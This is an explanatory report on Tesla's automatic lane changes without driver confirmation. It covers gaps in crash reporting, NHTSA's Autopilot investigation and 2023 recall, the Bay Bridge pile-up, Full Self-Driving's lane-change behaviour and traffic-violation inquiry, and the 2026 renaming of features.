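No published data show whether European drivers who have to confirm lane changes crash less often than US drivers who don't have to. Comparing national crash rates wouldn't answer this, because roads, speeds, driver training and crash reporting all differ. The software differs too, and RDW warns that the European and US versions of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) aren't comparable. RDW's own analysis compared Teslas with and without the system in Europe.

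The staggered approvals now allow a better test. Tesla could compare collisions per motorway lane change in each country before and after approval, using countries still waiting for approval as a control. Because Dutch drivers got the new system in April and Italian drivers in November, its effect would be easier to separate from a general change in traffic or weather. The new system also has different software and stricter driver monitoring, so the test would not isolate the effect of removing the confirmation.

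## What has happened on the road since 2019?

Teslas have had collisions while changing lanes without confirmation, but the clearest cases are the eight that Tesla reported for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in late 2025. Tesla doesn't appear to have published a similar count for Navigate on Autopilot, and US crash reports can't provide one. Federal investigators have learned much more about how drivers behave while Autopilot is steering, which matters because Navigate on Autopilot relies on drivers to stop bad lane changes.

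### What the crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was running at the time or in the 30 seconds before. To blame one of these crashes on the lack of driver confirmation, an investigator would need to know that Navigate on Autopilot was active and not just Autosteer, that the car had started a lane change by itself, and that the driver had turned confirmation off.

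Tesla withholds much of what outsiders would need to work this out. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote in a letter to NHTSA (released by Markey's office, 2026) that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of such crashes as confidential business information. NHTSA can read the redacted parts, but when it investigated Full Self-Driving in 2025, it still had to ask Tesla which automation system was engaged in each incident (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

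Carmakers also don't have to report how far their cars have driven. Suppose the reports did record the setting, and listed 30 crashes with confirmation off and 10 with it on. If the drivers with confirmation off had driven five times as far, they would have had fewer crashes per mile. Without the mileage, nobody can use these reports to tell whether removing the confirmation led to more crashes.

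Owners can complain to NHTSA directly and may name the feature they were using, but they can be wrong about it. In Banks and colleagues' road test, four drivers misjudged whether Autopilot was on. Complaints also cover few crashes, including only 12 of the 467 on which NHTSA based its main findings about Autopilot.

Tesla doesn't know about every crash either. NHTSA found that the company mostly receives automatic data about crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. Airbags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. A sideswipe during a lane change is probably less likely than a head-on impact to set off these devices, so Tesla's data may be especially incomplete for lane-change crashes.

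The senators also objected to how Tesla counts crashes for its public claims about Full Self-Driving. Tesla counts a crash only if the system was active within the five seconds before impact. If a car starts a bad lane change and hits a barrier eight seconds after the driver takes over, the crash falls within NHTSA's 30-second window but outside Tesla's. The senators wanted stricter rules and took much of their criticism from a Reuters investigation. However, NHTSA itself describes the federal reports as an early warning of defects, and says it hasn't adjusted the counts for distance driven.

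### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas using it crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. It widened the investigation in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

Investigators studied camera video, data recorders and logs from the cars in 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022. For another 510 crashes, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, though they had video and logs for some. They also tested cars and compared Autopilot with other companies' systems.

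| NHTSA's category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident, leaving cruise control on | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving beta | 75 | 1 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
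| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The main findings are based on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which summarises the case, reports 14 deaths in those crashes.

The table has no row for lane changes. NHTSA defined Autopilot as cruise control and Autosteer running together, so a car following its lane and a car changing lanes under Navigate on Autopilot would both count as using Autopilot. Crashes during lane changes could be in several rows. If a Tesla moved over and hit a slower vehicle, the crash would fit the first row. If it cut in front of a faster car that then hit it from behind, investigators might have blamed the other driver, but NHTSA doesn't explain how they judged fault.

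### Drivers who had time to react

In 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for ten seconds or more. NHTSA could also check what drivers did before 135 crashes. Drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82 percent of these crashes, and steered that late or not at all in 78 percent.

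By the earlier estimate, a driver needs three to five seconds to cancel a lane change. Many of the drivers in these crashes had that long and still did not act in time, even though the danger was in front of them. A car approaching from behind in the next lane is harder to notice.

NHTSA was studying crashes, and drivers who noticed the hazard and braked mostly didn't have one, so these percentages don't show how often drivers in general would miss a dangerous lane change. The findings show that some drivers fail to react for many seconds, and that Tesla's warnings didn't prevent this.

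NHTSA found that drivers crashed despite meeting Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. This weakens the case for the hands-on-wheel check that Tesla required before unconfirmed lane changes.

The crashes after accidental steering inputs point to a different problem with vetoing lane changes. In 43 of the 55 that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's steering had switched off Autosteer. The cruise control kept running as the car drifted out of its lane. These weren't failed lane changes, but holding the wheel to stop a lane change can also switch off Autosteer and leave the cruise control on.

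NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that did a great deal and was easy to switch on. It called Tesla an outlier among the companies it compared. Tesla also had more crash reports than its rivals, but most rivals relied on customers to report crashes. NHTSA therefore looked at how avoidable the crashes were instead of relying on the counts.

### The December 2023 recall

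On 12 December 2023, after several discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every US car with any version of Autopilot, 2,031,220 in all. Tesla accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update. By January 2026, Tesla had fixed 2,007,492 cars, or nearly 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

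According to Tesla's description, quoted by Teslarati, the update made visual alerts more prominent and simplified switching Autosteer on and off. It also added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and stop signs, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

None of these measures mentions lane changes, and according to Tesla's manuals, US drivers can still turn confirmation off. The recall affected unconfirmed lane changes only indirectly. Drivers who lose Autosteer also lose Navigate on Autopilot, so those who know this may be more careful to respond to warnings. The extra checks away from highways did little for Navigate on Autopilot, which works only on highways.

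On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the remedy was adequate. One part of the remedy let drivers activate Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. Before that, a driver who pulled once expecting the car to steer would get only cruise control. NHTSA noted that on cars already on the road, drivers had to find the new setting in a menu and switch it on. They could also switch it back, and NHTSA's testers did so while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the stricter attention checks, and NHTSA planned to evaluate that change.

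Drivers can also choose whether lane changes require their confirmation. NHTSA objected to letting drivers choose whether to use a remedy for a defect, but it did not say that unconfirmed lane changes were a defect.

### The Bay Bridge pile-up

The best-known crash that may have involved a lane change started by the car happened on 24 November 2022. A Tesla Model S on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge moved into the far left lane and braked from about 55 mph to about 20 mph, according to the California Highway Patrol. Eight vehicles crashed, and nine people needed treatment. The Tesla's driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on. In the federal crash data, Tesla reported that driver assistance had been running within 30 seconds of the crash.

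The car may have been using Navigate on Autopilot, despite what the driver said. At that time, the Full Self-Driving beta used its own software on city streets, but customers' cars generally switched to the older Autopilot software on highways. Tesla began replacing that older software for customers in March 2023 and wrote in the release notes that it was more than four years old, so it dates from about the time Navigate on Autopilot first appeared.

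This makes an unconfirmed lane change by Navigate on Autopilot a plausible explanation, but not the only one. The feature needed a destination in the navigation system, and the driver may not have set one. The driver could also have requested the lane change with the turn signal, or confirmed one the car suggested. The federal 30-second rule doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, since driver assistance would have been running in all of them.

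Confirmation might not have prevented the crash. The Tesla became dangerous because it slowed down in a fast lane, which a driver asked to approve the lane change would have had no reason to expect. Consumer Reports' test car had also braked after merging in 2019, though much less severely. The driver on the bridge could still have pressed the accelerator. The crash is therefore better evidence that drivers can be slow to correct the car than that the lack of confirmation caused it.

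### Full Self-Driving changes lanes by default

In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of customers a beta version of Full Self-Driving that could drive on city streets. The car stopped at traffic lights, turned at junctions and changed lanes while the driver watched. Tesla opened the beta to every North American buyer of the package in November 2022, on the day of the Bay Bridge crash. The March 2023 update extended the same software to highways.

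NHTSA's crash review, which covers the first part of this expansion, includes 15 crashes involving the beta up to August 2022 and 60 in the following year. Far more people were using the beta that year, and the figures include no mileage, so the increase doesn't show that the software got worse.

Drivers had to opt in to unconfirmed lane changes in Navigate on Autopilot, but Full Self-Driving normally changes lanes without driver confirmation. Drivers can still request a lane change with the turn signal or cancel one that the car has started. Someone who subscribes for help in city traffic therefore gets unconfirmed lane changes on every road.

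City streets also add the risk of a head-on collision. On a controlled-access highway, traffic in the next lane is going the same way, and the fast car in the earlier example gained only 29 feet per second. If a Tesla doing 40 mph moves into the path of an oncoming car at the same speed, the gap closes at 117 feet per second. If the driver takes three seconds to respond, the cars will be about 350 feet closer by then.

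In October 2025, Tesla brought back the name Mad Max for a new Full Self-Driving speed profile. Tesla said in the release notes that it drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry, previously the most assertive profile. Unlike the original Mad Max setting, the new profile also affects how fast the car drives. NHTSA said that month that it was in contact with Tesla about the profile and that the driver remained responsible.

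More frequent lane changes give a supervising driver more to check, and higher speeds leave less time to do it. Tesla hasn't published collision rates for each profile, so nobody outside the company can say how much this affects safety. Its good overall results from October and November 2025 combine all the profiles, and people who choose the Mad Max profile may differ from other drivers.

### The inquiry into traffic violations

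NHTSA opened an inquiry into Full Self-Driving a few days before the new profile arrived. The inquiry covers about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reported incidents, involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists driving through red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic as the two most common problems.

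The agency had 18 complaints, two crash reports from Tesla and two media reports about wrong-way driving. They described cars that entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line, or tried to turn onto a road despite wrong-way signs. Other cars went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a straight-only lane. Some people complained of more than one of these problems, so the numbers overlap.

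In some incidents, the car appeared to change into an opposing lane, giving the driver little notice or chance to intervene. NHTSA accepts that Level 2 drivers are responsible for the car and must obey traffic laws, but it wants to know whether an unexpected manoeuvre can leave them unable to do so. This is the main problem with relying on the driver to veto a lane change, and the agency is treating it as a possible defect in the car as well as a mistake by the driver.

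By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. Among other things, it required Tesla to state for each incident whether the car alerted the driver and how many seconds passed before the alleged violation. For crashes, NHTSA wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the car's planned path, any turn signal it switched on, whether it detected the driver's hands, and what the driver did. Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have stepped in.

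These answers could show how much warning drivers get, a measurement that has been missing since 2019. They would cover only alleged violations by Full Self-Driving, and Tesla may try to keep them confidential. Still, a few dozen reliable timelines would be more informative than data from millions of miles with no record of what the driver saw.

Tesla took months to respond. In January 2026, it told NHTSA that a keyword search had produced many irrelevant records and that it still had 8,313 to review by hand, at about 300 a day. It expected to process ten incidents a week for the detailed questions, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). It also complained that it was already answering two other large requests from the agency. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla asked for more time again in February, and described a pattern of delays. In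 March, NHTSA gave the company until 17 April to finish its answers about individual crashes.

There is no public sign that NHTSA has since closed the inquiry, upgraded it or obtained a recall over these violations. In March, the agency upgraded a separate investigation into how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, as Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported. That investigation began in October 2024 and has reached the stage that typically precedes a potential recall.

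### Navigate on Autosteer and the California dispute

Tesla renamed Navigate on Autopilot in a software update released on 28 February 2026. According to the release notes, copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9* (2026), the update changed only the features' names, not how they behave. The same update renamed the "FSD Computer" to "AI Computer".

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, had accused Tesla of false advertising over the names of its driver-assistance features. In December 2025, a judge found that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively and proposed suspending its licences for 30 days. The department gave Tesla time to change its marketing, then announced in February 2026 that the company had done so and wouldn't face a suspension. The update reached cars later that month.

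Tesla didn't explain the renaming in the release notes. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that many people saw it as a response to pressure from regulators, and the dates make this likely. NHTSA had also criticised the word "Autopilot" in 2024 because it suggests that the driver isn't in control, and preferred terms such as "assist" or "team", which other carmakers used.

"Autosteer" is closer to that advice, since it names one thing the car does. But Tesla also renamed the Autopilot menu "Self-Driving", which if anything implies that the car can do more. The manual for older Model S cars sometimes calls the feature "Navigate on Self-Driving" and refers to a "Self-Driving stalk", apparently because somebody replaced the old word throughout. A few lines away, it warns that the feature doesn't make driving autonomous. The feature is still labeled "beta" more than seven years after its release.

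### Who can still use the feature

Existing US owners can still use Navigate on Autosteer if their car and the package they bought include it. But Tesla stopped including Autosteer with new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026, and the next month it stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a single payment, leaving only a monthly subscription. New American owners who want the car to change lanes will therefore most likely subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which doesn't ask for confirmation.

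Europe still has only the version that requires driver confirmation. Tesla's support page *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* lists the feature as "upcoming" in the United Arab Emirates, along with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). For now, drivers there have Auto Lane Change.
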